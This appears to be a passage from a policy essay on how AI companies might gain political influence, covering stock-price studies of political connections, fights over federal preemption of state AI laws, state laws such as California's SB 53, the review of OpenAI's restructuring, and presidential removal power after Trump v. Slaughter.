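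Economists estimate the value of political connections from share prices. When sudden news makes a politician more or less powerful, they compare how the share prices of connected companies and similar unconnected companies change. If the news would otherwise affect both groups equally, the difference reflects what investors think the connection is worth. The method measures investors' expectations, so it cannot show what the politician actually did for any company.

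In *Estimating the Value of Political Connections*, Fisman studied Indonesia under President Suharto. Consultants in Jakarta had scored the largest business groups from 1 to 5 on how much their profits depended on political connections, and Fisman applied these scores to 79 listed companies. Between 1995 and 1997, six rumours of Suharto's ill health reached the stock market. Each time, the companies that depended more on connections lost more value. They did not do worse than others when Indonesia floated its currency in 1997, so they were not just more sensitive to bad news in general.

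The rumours only made it more likely that Suharto would go, so Fisman had to estimate the effect of a sudden death. For every 1% that the market fell on a rumour, a company's shares fell about 0.28 percentage points more with each step up the scale. He asked investment bankers how far the market would fall if Suharto died suddenly, and they most often said 20%. In a fall that size, shares would lose nearly 6 percentage points more with each step, so the best-connected companies would lose about 23 percentage points more than the least connected. As Fisman acknowledges, none of the rumours had caused anything like a 20% fall, so this is a large extrapolation.

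In *Estimating the Value of Connections to Vice-President Cheney*, Fisman, Fisman and colleagues (2012) studied companies whose boards had links to Dick Cheney, vice president under George W. Bush. They measured how the companies' share prices reacted to Cheney's heart attacks and to his selection as Bush's running mate, and how they moved with the chances of a Bush victory in 2000 and of war in Iraq. In every case, they estimated the value of the connection as zero, and the estimates were precise enough to make a large effect unlikely. They concluded that American institutions were good at stopping companies from profiting through personal ties to senior officials.

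On 21 November 2008, during the financial crisis, news leaked that Barack Obama would nominate Timothy Geithner, head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, as Treasury secretary. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times*, found that shares in financial firms with a connection to Geithner rose by about 12% more than those of other financial firms over the next ten trading days. When tax problems threatened Geithner's nomination in January, the connected firms lost some of that gain, though this effect was smaller and less certain.

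Acemoglu and colleagues measured a firm's connections to Geithner by his meetings with its executives, by the charity boards and other groups he shared with them, and by whether the firm was located in New York. All three measures gave similar results. They saw no sign of corruption. A general sympathy for big banks cannot explain the results either, because they compared connected firms with unconnected ones of similar size. Their preferred explanation is that Geithner would have to make huge decisions quickly, with little oversight, and would naturally turn to people he knew and trusted.

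The contrast with Cheney suggests that American safeguards work well in normal times and much less well in an emergency. But a vice president has little direct power over individual companies, whereas the Treasury secretary was about to decide which banks received public money. Cheney's connections were worth nothing to investors even as the country prepared for war, so a crisis alone may not make connections valuable. The official probably also has to be able to help particular companies.

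Access can be worth something in calmer times too. Brown and Huang, in *All the President's Friends*, studied White House visitor records from 2009 to 2015 and found that companies' shares tended to rise when their executives met senior policymakers, and that the companies won more government contracts afterward. The meetings may not have caused the contracts, since the White House may invite companies that are already doing well. After Trump's victory in 2016, companies with access to Obama's White House lost value compared with others. In 2024, shares in companies whose chief executives leaned Republican outperformed those with Democratic-leaning chiefs by 3.5 percentage points in the days after the election (Koch and Schiereck, in *How CEO donations drive stock prices*). Investors evidently expect companies to lose much of their political access when the government changes.

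An AI emergency could recreate the conditions of 2008. After a major cyberattack, a few officials might have to decide within days which company's systems should protect the country's power grids. After a crash in AI shares, they might have to decide which companies to rescue. Sacks, who called for the rescue of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, wrote in November 2025 that there would be "no federal bailout for AI." Weeks later he warned that a reversal of the investment boom could cause a recession. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and an opponent of Sacks, fears that the industry's friends in government would ask taxpayers to pay.

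### Who is seeking regulatory capture?

The companies and their allies accuse each other of trying to capture the government. In October 2025 Sacks said that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. He was accusing Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers of AI to get rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

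A large AI company could gain an advantage over smaller competitors by lobbying for regulation. A company needs many of the same lawyers, tests and reports whether it has 50 employees or 5,000, so regulation often costs small companies more in proportion to their size. Anthropic already does much of the safety testing it wants others to do, so a law requiring that testing would cost it relatively little.

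Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei responded with a statement describing the company's work with the government and calling for a national standard (Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025)). Anthropic's best defence is the text of the laws it has supported. California's SB 53, a safety law it endorsed in 2025, places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta but hardly any startups.

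Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei's fears were sincere. That is probably right, but sincere people can still support rules that also help their company, so the details of each proposal matter more than the motives behind it. In the autumn of 2026, several AI companies asked the government to coordinate a slowdown in AI development, and Sacks again warned of regulatory capture. His argument is stronger here because such an agreement could protect the leading companies from newcomers in a way that SB 53 does not, depending on who had to slow down and who set the terms.

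The dispute became more personal in August 2026. On a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him Amodei predicted that "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point" (Fortune (2026)). Because this account is second-hand, it is poor evidence of what Amodei believes, and even weaker evidence of what Anthropic has tried to do.

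Critics of Sacks and his allies make the opposite charge, that they want the industry to escape responsibility altogether. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety campaign group, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability." That is an exaggeration, since Anthropic favours more regulation and spends more on lobbying than OpenAI. But OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz spent months lobbying for the order against state AI laws and had an obvious interest in it.

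They reply that they are protecting small companies. Marc Andreessen called a patchwork of 50 state laws "a startup killer" and said that federal legislation was essential. This is a reasonable argument for one set of rules, but not for lenient rules, because a strict national law would solve the patchwork problem just as well. Sacks has gone further and told CBS that it is up to developers to make sure their technology is safe (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

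Sacks also has his own interests in the dispute. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, found from a company filing that two executives of Sacks's venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, are directors of Innovation Council Action, a group that opposes AI regulation and repeats his warnings about capture. The group's public leader, Taylor Budowich, is a former White House deputy chief of staff. Craft says it is not a donor to the group or involved in it, and that its employees may sit on boards in a personal capacity. The group promised to spend $100 million on the 2026 elections, but the money never appeared.

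### Does the government need the industry's experts?

Officials need to understand advanced AI to regulate or buy it sensibly, and many of the people who understand it best work for the companies that build it. The government pays much less than these companies and hires slowly. Bringing in a skilled outsider as an Army officer used to take more than 18 months and now takes about six, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026).

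In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, who had left OpenAI the year before. Three more joined in June 2026. Members serve at least 112 hours a year and can keep their company jobs. The Army says the first four advised on munitions supplies, investment in its factories, and drones. A spokesman defended the idea by pointing out that the country had often recruited business leaders in wartime (Breaking Defense, *Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve, form ‘Detachment 201’*, 2025).

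The Army requires these officers to withdraw from any matter that affects their financial interests. Palantir has an $823 million Army contract, and Sankar reportedly holds more than $200 million in its shares and options, according to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*. The recusal rule should keep him away from decisions on Palantir's contracts, but it is less effective for general advice that could benefit Palantir without mentioning it, such as advice that the Army should rely more on commercial software. The Democracy Defenders Fund, a watchdog group, has asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate whether the appointments broke conflict-of-interest law.

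The need for expertise is a good reason to consult companies, but a weaker reason to give their executives official positions while they still work for those companies. Officials can ask several rival firms the same question, publish the advice, and employ their own specialists to check it. Employing specialists matters most, because they can also tell when all the firms agree on something that serves their interests.

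The Commerce Department has such specialists at its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). But in November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been told to report informally to a White House office as well, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. If its findings had to please the White House, a company with friends there could more easily get a favourable finding. Independent specialists would be even harder to replace if one company pulled far ahead, because no rival developer would know enough to challenge what it told officials.

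## Federal attempts to override state AI laws, and how the states have resisted

A company that had won over every official in Washington would still have to obey the laws of fifty states. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a trade-group count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Federal preemption would override some of these laws and stop states from passing similar ones, so it matters greatly to any firm that hopes to control the rules.

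Suppose a firm has a 95% chance of stopping a strict AI law by lobbying in any one state. If each state decides independently, the firm has only about an 8% chance of stopping the law in all fifty. It may need to win in every state, because a company that sells one model nationwide often finds it easiest to follow the strictest large state's law everywhere. The firm's real odds would be better than 8%, since legislators copy each other's bills and hear from the same lobbyists. But if Congress reserves the subject for the federal government, the firm only has to stop a strict law at the federal level.

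Preemption also changes who benefits from deadlock in Congress. The states can now regulate AI when Congress does nothing. If Congress passed a broad preemption law with no end date, they would be barred from doing so until Congress acted again. A firm that liked this arrangement would only have to block a repeal.

Support for preemption extends beyond any one company, however. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz have lobbied for it, while Anthropic opposed the broadest version. The Trump administration has its own reasons for wanting it, including competition with China and a dislike of laws against algorithmic discrimination.

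### What can override a state law

Valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, but much of what the federal government does is not law in this sense.

| Federal measure | Can it cancel a state law by itself? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress | Yes | The FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed |
| Formal agency regulation | Yes, if Congress gave the agency the power | A disclosure standard that Trump told the Federal Communications Commission to consider |
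| Executive order | No, it instructs federal officials | Trump's order of December 2025 |
| Agency policy statement | No, it explains how the agency reads existing law | The Federal Trade Commission's proposal of July 2026 |
| Funding condition | No, but a state that keeps its law loses the money | Limits on broadband grants |
| Federal lawsuit | Only if a court finds the state law invalid | The Justice Department's suit over Colorado's law |

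The main federal attempts since December 2025 have used the weaker methods in this table. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has opposed each attempt, arguing that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Butler is right about the law, but a measure with no legal force of its own can still work if a state weakens its rules to avoid a lawsuit or keep a grant.

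### The moratorium and the executive order

Congress came closest to preemption in the summer of 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. The bill offered almost no federal rules to replace them. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The margin exaggerates how much senators disliked the idea. Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, also voted to remove it after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, collapsed. Blackburn wanted to protect Tennessee's law against AI imitations of musicians. Preemption is hard to pass even when one party controls Congress and the White House, because senators from either party may, like Blackburn, want to keep a law in their own state. Supporters tried again to pass preemption that autumn through the annual defence bill and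 failed.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), on 11 December 2025. The order required the attorney general to set up a task force within 30 days whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court. It also required the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days and to deny states with listed laws some of the money left over from a federal broadband programme. Other agencies had to consider whether they could withhold grants from states that refused to suspend such laws.

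The task force has a difficult job. The order suggests arguing that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce in other states. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though nearly all the farmers it affected were in other states, and rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it changes how companies operate outside the state. The order also suggests arguing that existing federal regulations override some state laws, but few federal regulations deal with AI.

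The funding condition may be more effective, although it too is open to challenge. Congress created the broadband programme and set its terms, and courts usually expect Congress to say clearly what a state must do to receive federal money. The order applies the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law." Even a legally doubtful condition puts pressure on a poor rural state that badly needs the money. California could more easily afford to lose it, so the condition is likely to work best on states with the least influence over the industry.

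The order also gave one adviser an unusual amount of influence. All six of its sections that assign work involve the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, then David Sacks. He had a say in which laws the Commerce Department listed, which grants agencies restricted and what legislation the White House proposed. He was therefore the obvious person for a company to persuade if it wanted the federal government to challenge a particular state law.

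### Colorado changes its law before a ruling

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the first broad state law on discrimination by AI systems. It required companies that built or used AI for important decisions, such as hiring, lending and housing, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Trump's order criticised the act by name, claiming it might force AI models to "produce false results."

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI (now SpaceXAI), sued to overturn Colorado's AI law, and so did the Justice Department. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements."

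The company and the administration got much of what they wanted, but they may not have caused it. Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. In 2025, months before Trump's order, they postponed its start to June 2026. Colorado businesses had also been asking for changes. The lawsuits probably made legislators more willing to compromise, since they were running out of time, but the state might have weakened the law anyway.

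Colorado changed its law before any judge ruled on whether the original was valid. Other states that want a similar law have no ruling to rely on, and their legislators may conclude that passing one would bring a federal lawsuit. For a company, this can be better than a trial, where it might lose and give every state a favourable precedent.

On 1 July, about seven weeks after Colorado replaced its law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement about laws of this kind. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the proposal specifically mentions the law Colorado had repealed. In his order, Trump had directed the FTC's chairman to produce the statement, although Congress designed the agency to be independent of the president.

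The legal theory begins with the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. Under this theory, if a state law makes a company change an AI model's truthful answer to avoid unequal results, the changed answer deceives the user. The state would then be requiring what federal law forbids, so federal law would override the state law.

This argument has two weak steps. First, a company can often reduce discrimination without making its system state anything false, for example by no longer using postcodes to rank job applicants. Second, a policy statement only gives the agency's opinion, so the FTC would still have to persuade a court that the FTC Act itself overrides the state law. EPIC told the FTC in July that the agency had no power to preempt state law. Even if EPIC is right, the policy statement could influence a state legislator who wants to avoid a court case.

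### Minnesota keeps its law in force

In 2026, Minnesota passed a narrower law banning AI "nudification" tools. It applies to anyone who controls a website, app or software that lets users turn pictures of people into nude or sexual images. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, explains that a company can be liable even if it did not know about or intend the image. The penalty can reach $500,000.

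xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, and argued that it violated the First Amendment. The company said its policies already forbade users to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Its complaint about strict liability is reasonable, because a user may get around a company's safeguards. The Justice Department filed a statement in the case arguing that the ban went further than federal law and that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry. It took no position on whether the judge should block the ban.

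On 31 July the judge, Donovan Frank, declined to issue an emergency order because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed, which suggested that it faced no immediate harm. On 4 September he refused to block the law while the case continued, again mainly because of the delay. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he also found that xAI would suffer no irreparable harm and that the public interest strongly favoured the state. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that he reached this last conclusion "without hesitation", citing the state's interest in protecting people from the spread of such images.

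The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional or discuss xAI's chances of winning. xAI appealed the same day and may still win. A company that files earlier, or that can show the law will cost it a great deal, might persuade a judge to block another state's law.

Minnesota did better than Colorado partly because its law was easier to defend. Few politicians want to argue for nudification apps, and most ordinary businesses can obey the ban without doing anything. Colorado's law would have affected hospitals, landlords and employers across the state, so a company that opposed it had many local allies. The two cases suggest that federal backing for a lawsuit matters less than whether the state still supports its law when it is sued.

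### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the most powerful AI models, and both remain law. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a level only a few companies have reached. Its main duties fall on the largest of these developers.

These companies must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a report on its abilities and the results of their risk assessments. They must also tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report dangers, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

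New York's law, which Alex Bores co-wrote, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its disclosure rules are nearly the same as California's, but companies have only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write some more detailed rules. Illinois has also passed a law, which adds outside audits.

These laws mostly require companies to disclose what they do and to keep their own promises, and none of them limits how dangerous a model may be. Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that a company can comply with California's law by publishing a document that covers the required topics but reveals very little. He gives the example of xAI, whose framework describes its safety practices briefly and in general terms. California has no realistic way to make xAI provide as much detail as its competitors do.

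Still, these laws limit a firm's power. They give officials outside the federal government information about what the firm is building, and they give state attorneys general a reason to act if the firm lies. A president friendly with the firm could not order those attorneys general to drop a case.

### From a ten-year ban to a federal floor

In March 2026, the White House released a framework recommending that Congress pass a law setting a "minimally burdensome national standard". The bill that attracted the most attention came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who wanted more oversight of AI.

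They released a draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would have created federal rules on safety plans, incident reports and outside audits, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In return, it would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a document from Trahan's office listed state laws that the federal rules would replace, including the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and a California law that makes developers summarise their training data.

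The draft's opponents worried most about which other laws it might cancel. Bullock notes that no earlier preemption law used the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could predict how courts would read it. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the provision in court. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that wants stronger AI rules, had already run advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state laws. Its president, Brad Carson, helped found Public First, the super PAC network that fought Leading the Future. The pressure therefore came from an organised side in the dispute as well as from the states.

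By the time Obernolte and Trahan formally introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, they had narrowed it. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in only three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate the companies and people who use AI, and apply their general laws to AI companies. But the bill no longer had a three-year limit. ARI objected that the ban on state rules would begin immediately, while the new system of private auditors would take years to set up.

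On 19 November Trahan published a summary of another version, which changes the bill to floor preemption, meaning that the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in force. She has not yet released the full text, and the bill's effect will depend heavily on how it defines "stronger". If New York requires faster reports but California requires more detailed ones, for example, a company could ask a court to decide whether either law is more protective than the federal rule. Companies with large legal budgets would benefit from vague wording.

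In less than eighteen months, the leading proposal went from a ten-year ban on most state AI laws to a minimum standard that states could exceed. If one firm or even the whole industry controlled AI legislation in Congress, the proposal should have moved toward overriding more state law. But Congress has not passed a federal law the industry dislikes either. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September.

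The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and Democrats will control both chambers of the next one. Any bill not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) argues that the midterms will not end the variety of state laws but could lead to a federal standard. Democrats will still need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and Trump can veto any bill that passes.

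The industry would also have little reason to support a federal floor. In a similar dispute over a national privacy law, StateScoop quoted an account of the companies' position that a federal standard has little point if it leaves strict state laws in place. Many Democrats will not vote to cancel those state laws, while many Republicans see no benefit in a federal law that keeps them. The most likely result in 2027 is probably no preemption, which would leave the states free to act.

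### The case for one national standard

The industry usually argues that a single national standard would reduce costs. A company that operates nationally may have to track dozens of laws with different definitions, deadlines and forms. If the rules differ enough, small companies may avoid some states or sell to a larger competitor, so strict state laws could strengthen the large firms they were meant to restrain.

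CCIA's chief economist estimated in 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, so nearly the whole estimate depends on how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity. Because CCIA supplied its own assumptions about both, the estimate is weak evidence, although the costs that small companies face are real.

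There is also a democratic argument for federal preemption. AI developers usually train one model and sell it everywhere, so California's legislature can in effect set rules for people in Ohio, who did not elect it. Decisions about a technology that affects the whole country arguably belong to Congress, which the whole country elects.

Bullock makes the best argument that doesn't depend on the industry's interests, which is that only the federal government can regulate the most dangerous models well. It has far more money and technical expertise than any state, it is responsible for national security, and its agencies have decades of experience turning general laws into detailed rules. Such expertise takes years to build, and the country may need it soon.

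Illinois's audit law requires auditors to be competent and follow accepted practice, but it gives no agency clear power to define what that means. AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, so Bullock expects auditors to compete by being easy to satisfy, until the audits are worth very little. A federal agency with the power to license auditors and revoke their licences could prevent this.

The federal government can intervene in AI even without a federal AI law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Whether or not this was wise, officials were improvising with powers designed for other purposes, and Anthropic had no chance to contest the decision first. The FRONTIER Act would replace this improvisation with a formal process.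 According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version, the government could suspend a dangerous model for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination. A final order would require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and would expire after 90 days unless officials made a fresh finding. The company could challenge an order at a hearing and then in court.

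These arguments make a strong case for a federal law, but only some of them support overriding stricter state laws. Congress could give a federal agency all the expertise and power Bullock wants and still let California impose stricter rules. Bullock himself opposed the June draft because it preempted too much. The argument for uniformity is strongest for things a company can't vary by state, such as how it trains a model or prepares its safety plan, and weaker for things it can easily vary, such as whether an app offers nudification or whether an employer tells applicants that software will rank them.

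A single regulator would also be easier to capture than many. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, one Commerce Department official, appointed by the secretary of commerce, would write the rules, receive the incident reports and license the auditors. A firm with enough influence over the secretary could weaken the whole system. The bill has one important safeguard: state attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and seek the same penalties as the federal government, up to $1 million per violation per day. A captured federal agency could still write lenient rules, but it would not have sole control over enforcing them.

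### Pressing one state at a time

The states are a strong defence as a group, but many are weak individually. A state's legislature may meet for only a few months a year and employ hardly anyone who understands AI. The state may also depend on federal money, or on the jobs and taxes that one company brings. Amalgamated Copper used this kind of weakness in 1903, when it closed its mines to force the Montana legislature to meet, and succeeded.

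In 2026 the White House opposed a Utah AI safety bill proposed by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator who had once worked for Google. The bill used the same computing threshold as California's law and would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and, if children were likely to use their chatbots, explain how they would protect those children. A House committee approved it unanimously. On 12 February the White House told the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

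The White House did not need a lawsuit or a grant condition in Utah, because Republican legislators had good reason to avoid a dispute with a Republican president. A company with influence in the White House could use the same party pressure against bills in any state whose leaders belong to the president's party, but it would be much less useful in California or New York. Voters in Fiefia's district still backed him in June, when he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, though many things besides AI affect a local primary.

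New York weakened its own AI law without any federal order. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. After heavy lobbying by technology companies, Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes that brought the law close to California's. The final version omits the ban, which was the bill's strictest provision, and its highest fine is $3 million.

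A company can also threaten to leave. Delaware gets more than a quarter of its state revenue from fees and taxes on companies that incorporate there, often without an office in the state. After Musk moved Tesla's incorporation to Texas and reports said Meta might follow, Delaware changed its corporate law in March 2025 to make it harder for shareholders to sue over deals that benefit a controlling owner. The threat is much less useful against a law like SB 53, which applies to any large developer doing business in California, wherever it has its headquarters.

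Counties are even weaker than states. In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI began running gas turbines at a data centre in 2024 without air pollution permits. The Shelby County Health Department held that temporary turbines did not need them. In July 2025 it issued a permit for 15 turbines, after environmental groups had counted as many as 35 on the site. The county had far fewer technical staff than the company, and the project it had to judge promised it a lot of tax revenue. Some other counties have refused data centres, so a local government can resist if enough residents want it to. But states can overrule their counties, just as Congress can overrule the states. California's SB 53, for example, prevents the state's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on catastrophic risk from advanced AI.

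This kind of pressure does not always succeed. CCIA testified against SB 5, a broad AI bill in Connecticut, and wrote to Governor Ned Lamont in May 2026 asking him to veto it, but he signed it. To prevent strict laws everywhere, the industry would have to win such disputes in every large state, every year, which helps explain why it puts so much effort into preemption.

### The review of OpenAI's restructuring

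The most direct confrontation between states and a leading AI company arose under charity law rather than AI law. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which later controlled the business that developed ChatGPT. In December 2024 the company announced a plan to turn that business into a more conventional company that the nonprofit would no longer control. State attorneys general make sure that charities use their assets for their stated purpose. OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, so the attorneys general of both states, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, could have gone to court to stop the plan.

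Investors had made tens of billions of dollars in funding for OpenAI conditional on the restructuring. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, the company agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. Jennings and Bonta continued to negotiate until October, when they said they would not oppose a revised plan. Under that plan, the nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors. The directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model.

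By the enforcement test, this is good evidence against informal rule. Two state officials made OpenAI, one of the world's most valuable private companies, change a plan that mattered enormously to it, when the federal government showed no interest in doing so. OpenAI could not avoid them by persuading the president, since neither answers to him, and it had to satisfy both.

But the result was a compromise, and critics thought the states had settled for too little. The nonprofit received a stake of about 26% in a company it had controlled outright. Almost all of its directors also sit on the company's board, so largely the same people run the business and are supposed to supervise it. If they fail to supervise it, a future attorney general will have to notice and be willing to go to court.

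OpenAI also had some leverage. The press reported in September 2025 that its executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the plan, which the company denied. When Bonta announced the agreement, he listed OpenAI's promise to remain in California among the concessions he had won. Because the state values the company's presence, it has something to lose in future disputes with OpenAI.

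None of the preemption proposals would have prevented the attorneys general's review of OpenAI. Both the 2025 moratorium and the bills that followed it exempted laws that apply generally, as charity law does. But the attorneys general had this power only because OpenAI had started as a charity. They could not have used it against Google, Meta or SpaceXAI, which began as ordinary businesses.

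## Presidential power over agencies and companies, and how far courts limit it

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could hold out against OpenAI partly because no president could fire them. Few federal regulators still have that protection. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will, and its reasoning extends to most other independent agencies. A president with this much control can greatly help or harm a company, depending on whether he likes it.

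### The ruling on independent agencies

Congress gave the FTC five commissioners with seven-year terms, and let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." When Franklin Roosevelt fired a commissioner without such a reason, the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Congress later gave the leaders of many other agencies similar protection. DLA Piper (2026) lists several agencies where the dissenting justices in *Slaughter* thought this protection was now at risk, including the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the board that hears appeals from dismissed civil servants. The two energy regulators matter to AI companies because data centres need so much electricity.

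In March 2025 Donald Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of misconduct, and told them only that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and lost by 6 votes to 3.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts began from the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to one president. He reasoned that a president cannot carry out the laws alone, and that voters can hold him responsible for his subordinates only if he can remove them. Roberts argued that the first Congress accepted this in 1789 and that the Supreme Court confirmed it in 1926. The Court made an exception in 1935 because it thought the FTC exercised no executive power. Today the commission writes binding rules, enforces about 80 statutes and sues companies, and even Slaughter did not defend the 1935 description of it.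 Roberts added that agencies free of the president often end up answering to Congress instead.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, wrote that the ruling gave the president "power unknown even to the English Crown" (HR Dive), and that neither the people, Congress nor the Constitution had granted it (Talking Points Memo). She also argued that the majority had turned the president's duty to execute the laws faithfully into permission to defy them (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). *A President Unbound*, an article in the California Law Review, adds that Congress had relied on the 1935 decision for decades when it designed new agencies.

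Roberts's argument about accountability works well for decisions that voters notice, but less well for the ones a company would most want to influence, such as whether the FTC quietly closes an investigation. Few people will hear of the case, let alone choose a president because of it.

The Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, kept its independence for now. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court voted 5 to 4 to let Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, stay in office while she challenges her dismissal. The majority found that Trump had not given her proper notice or a chance to respond (Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*). Roberts wrote that the government's position would let a president remove a governor "at any time, for any reason", and that only Congress could make such a change, according to the ABA Journal.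 He also relied on the Fed's resemblance to the national banks that Congress chartered in the country's early decades.

This distinction isn't very clear-cut, since the Fed also writes and enforces rules for banks, much as the FTC does for other businesses. That hardly matters for AI companies, because the Fed doesn't regulate them.

### Is one person now enough?

Slaughter said the ruling would let presidents "fire watchdogs who won't put politics over principle, and replace them with lapdogs" (FedManager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power*). A company that wanted a full FTC to drop a case used to need the support of three of its five commissioners, and by law no more than three could belong to one party. Now the company can ask the president to dismiss any commissioner who refuses. The president may not have to dismiss anyone, because commissioners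 who know he can fire them will probably hesitate to oppose him.

The public also loses a source of information. A commissioner from the other party could read the evidence in a case and publish a dissent if the majority dropped the case for bad reasons. The FTC now has two members, both Republicans, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) points out that a president can leave the opposition's seats empty. Two days after the *Slaughter* ruling, those two members voted for the proposed policy statement that Trump had ordered against state AI laws.

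*Slaughter* changed less for AI companies than for many other businesses, because the president already controlled the Justice Department (which also brings antitrust cases), the Commerce Department (which runs export controls) and the Pentagon. The ruling makes it easier for a firm to influence appointments and escape enforcement, but harder to keep those advantages when the governing party changes. Commissioners friendly to a firm could once stay for years after the president who chose them had left. The next president can now dismiss them on his first day.

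The Justice Department's help for xAI is some of the best evidence that a company can benefit from friends in the executive branch. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI over pollution from a data centre. *Justice Department backs xAI in NAACP lawsuit over data center pollution* (Moon, 2026) reported that the department asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that xAI's operations were integral to those of the US military.

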